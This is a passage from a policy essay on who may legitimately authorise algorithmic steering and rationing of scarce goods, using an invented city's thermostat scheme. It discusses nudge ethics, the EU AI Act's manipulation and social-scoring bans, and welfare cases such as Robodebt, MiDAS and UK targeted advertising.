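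Lazar's example for the third standard comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Phones could record who had been near whom, and a central database of contacts would have helped health officials trace infections but reduced privacy. To work properly on most phones, apps had to use a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple. The two companies chose a decentralised design that could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that they made a decision that belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

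Who decides matters even to someone who cares only about results, because mistakes are more likely to be corrected when the people affected can remove the decision-maker. Suppose two cities use the same thermostat preset and save the same 11 megawatts. In one, the council voted for the preset. In the other, a product manager at the software supplier chose it. If it turns out to be dangerous in top-floor flats, residents of the first city can vote the council out, but residents of the second can only complain to the supplier. Lazar goes further. He thinks the second city has lost some self-government even if the product manager never makes a mistake.

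He also suggests that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people. By that standard, an electricity supplier should draw more of its authority from the public than a music app should.

### Operators and developers

The operator knows the grid best and can act within minutes, so it makes sense for it to carry out the steering. But it also has a stake in whether the steering is judged to be justified. At EnergyHub's Texas payment rates of $12 to $40 per kilowatt, a company would earn between $132,000 and $440,000 for saving the invented city's 11 megawatts. Even an operator that earns nothing extra has a stake, because it will get more blame for a blackout than for a hot bedroom.

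Some AI developers have published rules on manipulation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models requires them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also describes two warning signs of manipulation: Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or would expect them to be upset on finding out. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 versions, prohibits using the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities the company tests for.

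These rules would prohibit some of the city's methods. A chatbot that followed Anthropic's rules could not send the exaggerated warning on its own initiative. But the ban covers only how Claude itself influences people. If an operator asks Claude to draft a message to residents, the question under the constitution is mainly whether helping would cause harm, which again means weighing the harms against the benefits. And software that only chooses when to send a message may not contain a language model.

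The developer also writes, interprets and revises the rules. The rules may be good, but residents did not choose them, and a resident who thinks a model has broken them has no obvious way to appeal. Like the contact-tracing protocol, the rules leave Lazar's question of authority unresolved.

### Could the operator defend it in public?

Anthropic's warning sign resembles a much older test. Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person acting could not announce its principle without defeating its purpose. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt a version from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this *publicity test*, a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens.

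The accurate warning passes the test easily. The operator could hardly announce that it made its opt-out button take 40 seconds because many people give up after 20. Whether the timed message passes depends on the reason the operator would have to admit for the timing. It could easily defend sending the message in the evening because people are at home, but not sending it then because they are too tired to refuse.

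An operator that only imagines announcing its methods can assume that people would approve. Publishing every message, along with the rule that decides who receives it, is a much harder test. But even publication protects people only from steering that the public would object to. If most residents dislike students, an operator might openly defend a plan that puts most of the burden on student flats.

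In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that these techniques work best when people are unaware of them. If he is right, an operator has to choose between honesty and effectiveness. Bovens distinguished between a government announcing that it uses such techniques and disclosing each use. A general announcement is easy but tells people little. As a compromise, he proposed that an alert person should be able to spot each nudge.

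Experiments on defaults mostly suggest that nudges can still work when people know about them. The study of end-of-life care mentioned earlier appears to be *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), by George Loewenstein and colleagues. Participants filled in a hypothetical form about the treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide, with one option already selected. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them choose again. The default still influenced both groups.

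In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could give part of their payment to climate protection. Setting a default amount raised contributions. Telling participants that the default might influence them, what its purpose was, or both did not significantly reduce its effect.

If a default works just as well after disclosure, an operator can be honest about it and still steer people, but the disclosure has not helped many of them resist. In a 2016 study of consumer choices, Mary Steffel and colleagues found that disclosure alone did little to weaken defaults, while asking people to spell out their preferences first did more. A notice lets people challenge the steering, but a resident who wants to make up her own mind may need to be asked a question such as "how warm can your home safely get?" before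 she sees the preset.

These results may not extend to other methods, such as messages timed to reach people when they are tired. A default can keep working after people are told about it because leaving it alone is still the easiest thing to do, but a timed message might stop working once the timing is explained.

The city could find out by telling a random half of households how the preset works and why. If 90 per cent of the uninformed half keep it and 80 per cent of the informed half do, about one in nine of the uninformed households that kept it would have refused if they had been told.

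### The power to object

Knowing about a policy is of limited use to people who cannot change it. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. For example, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind. Pettit calls freedom from this kind of power "non-domination", and thinks a state can interfere without dominating its citizens if they control it and can contest what it does.

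On this view, an operator that can alter 90,000 thermostats whenever it likes would dominate residents, however rarely it used the power. An easy override lets each household reject the preset on a given night, but it does not let residents challenge the rule that decides when the preset comes on, or the data the operator keeps about who overrides it.

Andreas Schmidt answers the republican objection in *The Power to Nudge* (2017). He argues that public nudging need not put people under alien control if it is suitably transparent and democratically controlled. He adds that private companies already nudge people in ways the public can neither see nor control, so public nudges can reduce alien control by limiting the companies' influence. In the city, residents have more say over the council than over a thermostat maker.

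Schmidt's argument is strong for a fixed preset that a council has approved, but weaker for adaptive steering. A council can debate one default, but when software changes thousands of messages every evening, the council can debate little except the limits on the software's choices. Those limits would have to be narrow, for example a list of approved messages and a ban on using any sign of illness or fatigue.

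Objecting takes time and confidence, as completing a form does, so a frail patient may be the least likely to contest a system that endangers her. A patients' group or an ombudsman should therefore be able to bring a complaint for a group of people without first finding one of them willing to start it.

### Experts and the reasons they give

Doctors know which patients would die first without power, and engineers know how close the grid is to failing. But that knowledge isn't enough to decide whether to protect only the 500 patients at highest risk or to give the other 1,500 a chance.

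The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin faced a similar problem in American healthcare, where insurers have to refuse some treatments. They doubted that people would agree on principles detailed enough to decide every case, so they proposed a fair procedure instead, which they called "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions:

1. **Publicity.** The decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
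2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
3. **Revision and appeals.** People can dispute a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
4. **Enforcement.** Someone makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

If a panel reserved some of the city's 500 protected places for lower-risk patients, it would have to publish the split and explain why it accepts more expected deaths than a strict ranking would cause. It could argue that everyone should have some chance, which is a relevant reason even to someone who rejects it. It could not justify a ranking by saying that the software produced it, because that does not explain why the ranking is right. If new data showed that the lower-risk group was in more danger than doctors had thought, the panel would have to review the split.

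The second condition is the weak point, because fair-minded people can accept a reason as relevant and still disagree about how much it should count, and the procedure does not settle that disagreement. The procedure is more useful for ruling out bad reasons, such as a patient's popularity or the operator's convenience. It would also rule out much hidden steering, since people cannot appeal against a decision they do not know anyone has made.

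### Decisions that a state may not delegate

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions that software may not make, however well it performs. A decision belongs to this core if it determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences or needs moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human who can answer for the outcome must take part in making these decisions, not just review the results later.

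The proposal rests on the need for someone to bear responsibility, not on an assumption that people decide better. Software cannot be sacked or made to answer to a parliament. Better software increases the danger, because officials find it harder to disagree with a system that is usually right. Engin and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on benefits. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of debts later proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

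They answer three objections. One is that humans have already decided by writing the rules. They reply that these are the very cases that rules written in advance don't settle. Another is that a second AI could check the first, but they reply that this only adds another step without making anyone responsible. The strongest objection is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say that it improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

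A defender of automation could still argue that officials would fail more patients. Suppose software wrongly refuses 20 of the city's 2,000 medical households (1 per cent), while officials wrongly refuse 60 (3 per cent). Replacing the software with officials for the sake of accountability would then harm 40 more households.

The city can avoid most of this harm by letting the software grant exemptions immediately but having an official decide every case the software would refuse. A patient would be wrongly refused only if both the software and the official made a mistake. If their mistakes were independent, this would happen to 0.6 households on average. If officials deferred to the software, the number would rise back towards 20, so the city would have to check how often they disagreed with it. Medicare's WISeR pilot has a similar rule for denials.

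Cutting off power to homes is coercive and possibly irreversible, so it belongs in the core as well. If 900 homes have to lose power and an official needs two minutes to check each one, the checks take 30 hours. Fifteen officials could finish in two hours, which is fast enough if the forecast comes the day before but not if the grid is ten minutes from failing. For sudden failures, the city would have to decide in advance the order in which homes lose power, and Engin and colleagues might not accept that as a human decision about each home.

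Their criteria apply less well to steering, because changing one thermostat by three degrees seldom meets any of them. They therefore add a second level for patterns across many decisions, such as the effect of millions of content rankings on public debate. Such patterns need an institution that continuously monitors the whole population and has the power to intervene. The nine serious illnesses expected from the city's preset are also visible only in total. The proposal's second level covers damage to what a community can know or decide, so applying it to illnesses goes a little beyond the text, but the reasoning is the same.

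### What the public prefers

For *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021 about how scarce goods should be shared out. Respondents read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that a lottery would choose which nurses to vaccinate, and half read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and pick those who would benefit most. Each person saw only one version and rated it from 0 to 100.

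The lottery scored 37 on average and the doctors 61. The doctors scored higher in every country, although support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India, where the sample was mainly urban. Many bioethicists, by contrast, favour lotteries for choosing between patients with similar needs. The survey did not mention AI. The doctors also had information about need, which the lottery did not use, so people may have been supporting the use of that information more than they were supporting decisions by experts.

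People do not always follow their own reasoning about lotteries. In an earlier Dutch experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe, students imagined two patients and one hospital bed. Most said the patients deserved the bed equally, but only 17 per cent chose to toss a coin.

*Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) draws its main results from a November 2021 survey of a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents. Each parent read about a school district that had too few tutors and was considering an algorithm to predict which students would have to repeat ninth grade. Johnson and Zhang randomly varied the method the algorithm would replace.

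| Existing method | Parents who thought the algorithm was fairer |
|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | 81% |
| Simple rule | 61% |
| Counsellors' judgment or parents' requests | 54–56% |

The last figures are only just above half, with roughly 1,100 parents in each comparison. They also combine very different views: 70 per cent of parents with a college degree thought the algorithm fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40 per cent of those who had not gone beyond high school.

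The parents then learned that the algorithm had wrongly rated children who moved often as low need, because it lacked their old test scores. Many of these children came from poorer families. Most parents who had thought the algorithm fairer now opposed using it, and opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education, whose children were most likely to lose out.

Other surveys have found considerable support for algorithms. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues surveyed 172 people in the UK, and 69 per cent found the use of AI acceptable. In the online experiment reported in *Ruled by Robots*, more than 60 per cent preferred an algorithm to a human for redistributing money, yet participants rated the humans' actual decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Participants tolerated decisions that differed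 from their own ideals if some principle of fairness could explain them, but reacted strongly against decisions that fitted no such principle.

### Approval is not justification

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* concludes that its findings, if confirmed, "would give democratic legitimacy" to AI in liver allocation. That claims too much for a survey, even a much larger one. A survey records what people think of a description, but it does not authorise anyone to act or give people a way to appeal decisions or remove the decision-makers.

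The parents in Johnson and Zhang's study changed their minds after one paragraph of new information. They had sincerely approved of the system at first, but they thought it worked better than it did. Residents who approve of a preset without hearing about the nine expected illnesses are in the same position.

A large majority can also consist of people who bear little of the risk. If all 98,000 ordinary households in the city approve of a plan and all 2,000 medical households object, approval is 98 per cent. The medical households' objections may still be decisive, because their members are the ones who could die.

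Surveys are still useful evidence. They can reveal an objection that officials have overlooked, or show that a fair method needs a better explanation before people will trust it. In the vaccine study, low support for lotteries gives a government that wants one a reason to explain why, and perhaps to reconsider, but it doesn't prove the bioethicists wrong.

### What an elected council can and cannot judge

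An elected council has the best claim to authority over the city's steering, because residents can replace it. Engin and colleagues make a similar case for states over technology companies. But they also point out that Scotland and Wales run their own health services while the UK Parliament controls data protection and medical device regulation, so the body responsible for a health service may not control the rules for the AI used in it. Similarly, a city council could be responsible for an electricity plan but have no authority over patients' records.

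Councils make mistakes too. Medical households, at 2 per cent of the city, may be too few to affect an election. Members may not understand the software, or may sign a 15-year contract that prevents their successors from changing it. Engin and colleagues think a decision that prevents future challenges in this way is not fully legitimate, even if an elected council made it.

No single candidate can therefore do the whole job. In the invented city, it could be divided up like this:

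| Question | Who decides | Who can correct them |
|---|---|---|
| How likely and how deadly is a blackout? | Engineers and doctors, who publish a range | Outside experts with the same data |
| How short must supply be before steering starts, and which methods are allowed? | The council, before the summer | Voters, and courts where the law allows |
| Has supply fallen that low tonight? | The operator, using the published threshold | An auditor, the next day |
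| Is this home exempt? | Software may say yes, but only an official may say no | An appeals panel |
| Has the steering hurt anyone? | An independent reviewer with access to the records | The council and the public |

Under this arrangement, the software can still forecast demand, propose settings and grant exemptions in seconds. It does not decide how much harm justifies steering, or whether the city should keep using it.

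The emergency lie is the hardest case to fit in, because the operator has only ten minutes and the council cannot meet in that time. The council could decide in advance that software may never send a false warning, while accepting that an engineer might feel obliged to send one herself. She would have to give her records to the reviewer within a day, and she could lose her job if she had been careless in estimating the danger.

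## Do existing laws and courts reach indirect steering?

If an official refuses a ventilator patient an exemption from the city's cap, the patient can ask for reasons and appeal. But she has no decision to appeal if she gives up on page four of the form, or if she accepts the thermostat preset because a message reached her when she was tired. In both cases, the operator can say that she made the choice herself.

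Courts and regulators usually start from a decision about a particular person, so they may not be able to address indirect steering. The EU's AI Act is the obvious law to test because it bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, and an older EU law on personal data is also relevant.

### Decisions that software makes alone

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without a human if they use personal data and affect someone legally or significantly, with some exceptions. Courts and regulators have dealt with automated credit scoring under this rule.

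If the city's software refused exemptions without an official's involvement, the refusals would clearly be covered. If an official has to confirm each refusal, the decision is formally no longer solely automated. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the oversight often gave officials no meaningful control (cited in Dedyaev, 2026, *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*).

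Steering escapes the rule more easily. Software may decide on its own when to message a nurse, but one message seldom affects anyone significantly, and the nurse decides whether to accept the preset. This gives the operator an incentive to wear patients down with extra questions instead of refusing them, because a refusal is a decision they can challenge and the extra questions are not.

The GDPR also requires the operator to have a legal basis for processing personal data. To time its message, the operator has to work out from the nurse's meter when she gets home. A regulator could object to that use of her data without proving that anyone had manipulated her. The objection would be much weaker against a preset that is the same in every home, because the operator needs to know almost nothing about the residents.

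### The ban on manipulative AI, element by element

The relevant ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide, warns that the ban sounds as if it covers most of the consumer internet but is much narrower. Under the adopted text of *Article 5*, all of the following must be true:

1. Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system.
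2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
5. That decision causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban binds both the company that supplies a system and the body that uses it, so the city could not simply blame its supplier. But the ban covers only AI, so it does not apply to a 40-second delay that a designer writes into an ordinary opt-out page, though it may apply if software has learned to cause the same delay.

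The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) explain the techniques. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, as a hidden image might. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the guidelines, purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence or control behaviour, or objectively aim to do so. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The exaggerated warning would be deceptive if an AI system wrote or sent it.

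The timed message is a harder case if nobody programmed the software to target tired people. The words "objectively aim" seem to cover it, since the software picks that time only because people refuse less often then. But Freshfields reports that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions, and an operator would no doubt argue that the timing was incidental.

The disclosed default is unlikely to meet the third element, because a resident who can see the notice and undo the preset with one tap can still make an informed decision. The guidelines also allow lawful persuasion, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the accurate warning clearly qualifies.

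The fourth element limits the ban to people whose decisions changed. When the exaggerated warning raised acceptance by one percentage point, only about 1,000 of the 100,000 households decided differently because of the lie. Harm to the other 99,000 does not count, because the lie did not cause it.

### Does the ban leave well-meant manipulation lawful?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act does not prohibit the operator from lying as long as nobody is likely to come to significant harm. The Act's explanatory *Recital 29* describes significant harms as including sufficiently important damage to people's health or finances. Three hours in a slightly warmer room would not cause such damage, so the operator could lie to the whole city to save power, provided that the preset was safe.

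The operator's motives hardly matter under this provision. An operator is not exempt because it wants to prevent a blackout, and manipulating people only to avoid complaints is not an offence if the manipulation is harmless. Philosophers who think manipulation always damages autonomy would say it is never harmless. The recital also mentions autonomy, but damage to autonomy triggers the ban only if it leads to significant harm.

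Small risks to many people are harder to classify. In the invented experiment with the timed message, sending it when people were tired raised acceptance by 15 percentage points, which would add 15,000 households across the city. At one serious illness for every 10,000 homes, the expected number of illnesses among those households is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is about 78 per cent. For any one resident, however, the risk is only 1 in 10,000.

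That harm is "reasonably likely" for the group, though not for any one member. The ban refers to groups as well as individuals, which helps the residents, but a court would have to decide whether legislators intended tiny risks to be added up this way.

The text of the ban also does not provide for weighing the harm that manipulation causes against the harm it prevents. If the 1.5 illnesses count as likely harm, the operator would, on a plain reading, breach the ban even if the same message also saved four lives by averting a blackout. The law would then prohibit a manipulative message that does more good than harm, even though it would allow a pointless lie that hurts nobody.

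Gradual harm causes similar trouble. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, examines therapy chatbots that reinforce a person's low mood over weeks or months. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind because each conversation seems insignificant. He also doesn't think it is enough to tell people that they are talking to a machine, since there is some evidence that such labels make them trust it more.

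Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It could apply to software that has learned to lengthen the form for severely ill claimants, who might die without an exemption. It does not list tiredness, so the nurse would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a). The patient could use either provision only if somebody discovered that her form was longer than other people's.

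### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The operator breaches the ban if a person's score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban applies even without proof of significant harm.

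The Commission's examples include public bodies that distribute benefits. According to Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI*, a welfare agency may not use unrelated data to estimate which recipients of household allowances are likely to commit fraud. A labour agency may not use a score that includes unrelated facts, such as marital status, chronic illness or past addiction, to decide who gets employment support. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* (2025) gives origin and race as further examples of data that welfare agencies may not use in this way.

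The invented city would probably breach the ban if it ranked people lower on the housing list for often overriding their thermostats. Using the same record to choose participants for next summer's thermostat programme would be much safer legally, because the data would stay in the setting they came from. Ranking patients for protected places by their medical risk would also be much safer.

When the score decides only which message a household receives, it is difficult to call an accurate message unfavourable treatment, even if the software chose it because the household scored high for anxiety. The ban on social scoring therefore limits how an operator may ration but leaves it mostly free to use scores for steering.

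### The position in late 2026

The Commission's guidelines are not binding. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively and that each case must be assessed individually. National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Future of Privacy Forum reported in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under the bans.

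Under the Act, anyone, including an organisation, can complain to the authority about a prohibited practice, and the authority can also investigate on its own initiative. This suits cases of steering well, because a patients' group could report the city's lengthening form without first finding a patient who had received a refusal.

The right authority might be hard to find, however. Ireland's draft law of February 2026 would divide enforcement of the bans among its central bank, workplace relations commission, media regulator and data protection commission, coordinated by a new AI office. It isn't obvious which of the four would take a complaint about a thermostat.

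The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The Forum notes that most systems that fall under an exception to a ban are high-risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The bans therefore apply to allocation systems in the EU now, but most of the routine duties that might reveal a breach do not apply yet.

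### False debts in Australia and Michigan

There are no decisions under Article 5, so the best evidence on how legal checks perform comes from other countries and other laws. Two of the cases involve debts that people did not owe. In one, Australia's Robodebt scheme, it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable for the unlawful automated notices.

Michigan's MiDAS system treated unemployed people similarly. As Dedyaev describes it, the software could label a claimant a fraudster without human involvement and demand repayment with a large penalty. Between 2013 and 2015 it falsely accused about 40,000 people. They had a right of appeal but could hardly use it.

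Lawsuits eventually led to a settlement and a change in the law in 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that victims could seek damages for breaches of their constitutional rights, and in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement. Split equally among 40,000 people, that would be $500 each, which is very little for years under suspicion of fraud.

Both schemes were coercive, because the state threatened to take money that people did not owe. The courts were slow, but they had evidence. In Michigan, for example, each victim had received a finding that stated a sum of money, so lawyers could show what the state had done and what it had cost.

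### Help that nobody can appeal for

Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people who are likely to become homeless, so that staff can offer them help. Dedyaev treats this programme as the opposite of MiDAS. When the model wrongly flags someone, that person gets help they may not have needed and the county bears the cost. Preliminary assessments suggest the programme has substantially reduced homelessness, though the main experimental results are not yet published.

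Dedyaev records the quality of appeals in Los Angeles as "not applicable" because the system makes no decisions against anyone. A person the model leaves out loses no existing right and suffers no penalty.

This is too generous if the programme cannot help everyone who needs it. If the model misses a tenant who is about to lose her home, she goes without help because of a prediction she has never heard of. Rationing has denied her help just as it would have if the county had written to refuse her. Dedyaev's test considers who is harmed when the model flags someone wrongly, but this tenant is harmed because the model failed to flag her.

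That does not make the county's programme bad, and it is certainly better than falsely accusing people of fraud. But a court is unlikely to hear from the tenant. An outside evaluation could detect cases like hers by checking how many people who became homeless had received low scores.

### A default with a deadline

Another of Dedyaev's cases, HealthChoice Illinois, is closer to indirect steering. The state arranges healthcare for people on Medicaid through managed care plans. An algorithm selects a plan for anyone who does not choose one, and silence counts as consent. People have 90 days to switch plans before the assignment becomes fixed.

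For those 90 days, the assignment works like the city's preset. People who read the letter can change plans, but those who are ill or have moved house end up with the plan the algorithm chose. From day 91, the assignment is no longer a nudge, because the other options are gone.

The law authorised this default instead of restraining it, and the scheme grew to cover roughly 80 per cent of the state's Medicaid recipients while facing almost no outside pressure. Dedyaev does not show that the assigned plans were worse than the ones people would have chosen, so the case is evidence of how a default can become binding, not of how much harm it did.

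### Adverts that only their targets see

Among these cases, the British government's targeted advertising is the purest example of steering. *Influence government* (Collier, Flynn and colleagues, 2022) examined 154 public documents, including training materials, contractors' websites and accounts of 30 campaigns, and found that public bodies were combining their own records with commercial data to decide whose behaviour to influence and how.

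The Home Office sent fire safety advice through smart speakers to people who had recently bought candles, according to a government communications podcast cited in *Study finds government using personal data to target messages* (Hitchcock, 2021). A 2015 campaign more directly concerned a scarce good, donor organs. It used fake celebrity profiles that "matched" with young people on the dating app Tinder, then invited them to become donors.

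The National Crime Agency used threats as well as information. It showed adverts to people aged 14 to 20 with an interest in gaming when they searched for certain cybercrime services, saying that the services were illegal and that buyers could face action. Purchases of one type of attack stopped growing in Britain during the six-month campaign but rose sharply in comparable countries. Collier and colleagues regard this as some evidence that the adverts worked, but add that such campaigns are generally very hard to evaluate and that agencies have an incentive to exaggerate their success.

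Police forces have adopted similar methods. Slides from the University of Edinburgh (2023) describe how Police Scotland set up a strategic communications team in 2018 and moved from raising awareness towards trying to change the behaviour of particular groups.

A later study, *Influence government, platform power and the patchwork profile* (Collier, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), gives a better idea of the scale. The researchers collected 15,325 adverts by 363 British public bodies from a library run by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Many were harmless or helpful. Manchester's council, for instance, advertised "heat banks" to people over 65 in certain parts of the city.

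Other adverts used much more intrusive profiles. Since early 2022, Meta has barred advertisers from targeting people by characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Tower Hamlets Council, in London, still built a largely Muslim audience for an event on hate crime. It selected people who were interested in subjects such as Quran reading and modest fashion, or who had engaged with a lot of content during Ramadan, and excluded people interested in drinking or gambling. The researchers call this a "patchwork profile".

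The event may well have been useful to the people invited, but it shows that a platform's rule against using a sensitive characteristic achieves little when an advertiser can infer that characteristic from dozens of others.

These campaigns have no obvious victim. Someone who sees a fire safety advert has lost nothing that a court could measure, and she cannot appeal against it. Article 5(1)(a) would not help her, even if it applied in Britain, because accurate fire safety advice deceives nobody and is unlikely to do significant harm. Data protection law is more promising, since she might ask what right the Home Office had to information about her candle purchases.

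The harm may instead fall on groups. Collier and colleagues worry that adverts can stigmatise the communities they target and damage trust in the state when people find out about them. Mark Johnson of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, commenting on the findings in 2021, objected to the profiling itself.

The main difficulty is finding out that steering has happened. In theory, a targeted advert reaches only the people it targets, whereas anyone can see an insulting poster and journalists can report on it. One British campaign tried to reach young Black Londoners both online and through chicken restaurants. It caused a public outcry, but critics focused on the restaurants and largely overlooked the online adverts.

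Researchers could study the adverts in 2023 because political pressure had led Meta to open its advert library. Meta decides what the library contains, so outsiders can see a public body's steering only as far as a private company allows. Neither study by Collier and colleagues reports a court case or compensation for anyone the campaigns had targeted.

### How the checks compare

| Case | Kind of power | What people could challenge | What the checks achieved |
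|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Coercion | A debt notice | A Royal Commission established who was accountable |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Coercion | A finding of fraud, though appeals barely worked | Court cases, a change in the law and $20 million |
| Homelessness prevention, Los Angeles | Rationing | Nothing, because nobody receives a refusal | Outside evaluation, still partly unpublished |
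| Medicaid plans, Illinois | Steering, then a fixed assignment | The assigned plan, for 90 days | The law made the default binding |
| Targeted adverts, Britain | Steering | Nothing obvious | Publicity, through researchers and the press |

Courts did the most where the state had demanded money from identifiable people, and even then they acted late. In the other cases, the useful information came from evaluators and researchers, who could compare many people at once but had no power to order anyone to stop.

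New York's labour department introduced software to detect unemployment fraud during the pandemic and claimed it had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. When the state comptroller audited the department, officials there could not document the figure and refused to provide the data needed to check it. The comptroller had no power to force a change. A bill on the subject passed the state Assembly but never got a vote in the Senate, and the system became permanent.

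The law can reach some indirect steering, mainly through data protection and the right to complain about a prohibited practice. But someone first has to discover a pattern that no single resident can see, then find an authority with the power and the will to act on it.

### Do welfare systems drift towards control?

Dedyaev uses cases from Michigan, New York, Los Angeles and Illinois, along with two others, to argue that legal checks are working against a steady political pressure. Welfare software can help people or police them, and often does both. Officials can easily count the money saved or the fraud caught and cite it at budget time, but the evictions prevented are much harder to count. Routine politics therefore pushes systems from support towards control, in what Dedyaev calls a ratchet, and it takes a court, a new law or a scandal to push them back.

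The argument about counting is plausible, and New York's $36 billion supports it. The invented city would face the same temptation, because its meters record every megawatt the preset saves but it has no count of the patients who abandon a form.

The evidence for a ratchet is much weaker. Dedyaev scored six systems at 14 points in time on matters such as the quality of appeals and who bears the consequences of mistakes. One person did all the scoring, and the paper does not list the 52 documents behind the scores. Dedyaev chose each case to reveal a particular part of the mechanism, so the cases are not a random sample. Only three of the six moved towards control, those in Michigan, New York and Illinois.

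Two of those three were anti-fraud systems from the start. Dedyaev says MiDAS was presented as a way to deliver benefits quickly, but also that Michigan launched it to identify people receiving benefits fraudulently. When a system built to catch fraudsters accuses too many people, it has become a worse instrument of control, but it has not obviously changed from supporting people to controlling them.

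Dedyaev's classification of political events also builds in some of the result. Dedyaev counts Illinois writing its default more deeply into law as routine drift towards control, but counts Washington state's 2018 and 2022 laws strengthening support for young people leaving foster care as outside interventions. Both states used ordinary legislation. If Washington's laws are routine politics too, then routine politics can push towards support, and with little effort.

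The scoring is not always consistent either. Dedyaev reports that years of outside scrutiny did not change any of the six scores for a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts which children may be at risk of abuse or neglect. But one of the six scores covers the measures that officials report, and Dedyaev also describes the tool's public reporting as moving towards measures of support.

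By Dedyaev's own dates, Michigan's MiDAS system stopped making automated fraud findings in 2015, before most of the legal victories. The lawsuits mainly won recognition and compensation for the victims. This conflicts with Dedyaev's claim that Michigan needed one administrative decision to switch MiDAS on and nine years of litigation to switch it off. The comparison also leaves out the work of building the system.

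The six cases show that control can become entrenched and that an auditor without powers may not dislodge it, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need to follow a large group of welfare systems from their launch, including those that never end up in court, and have several people score them without knowing what the theory predicts.
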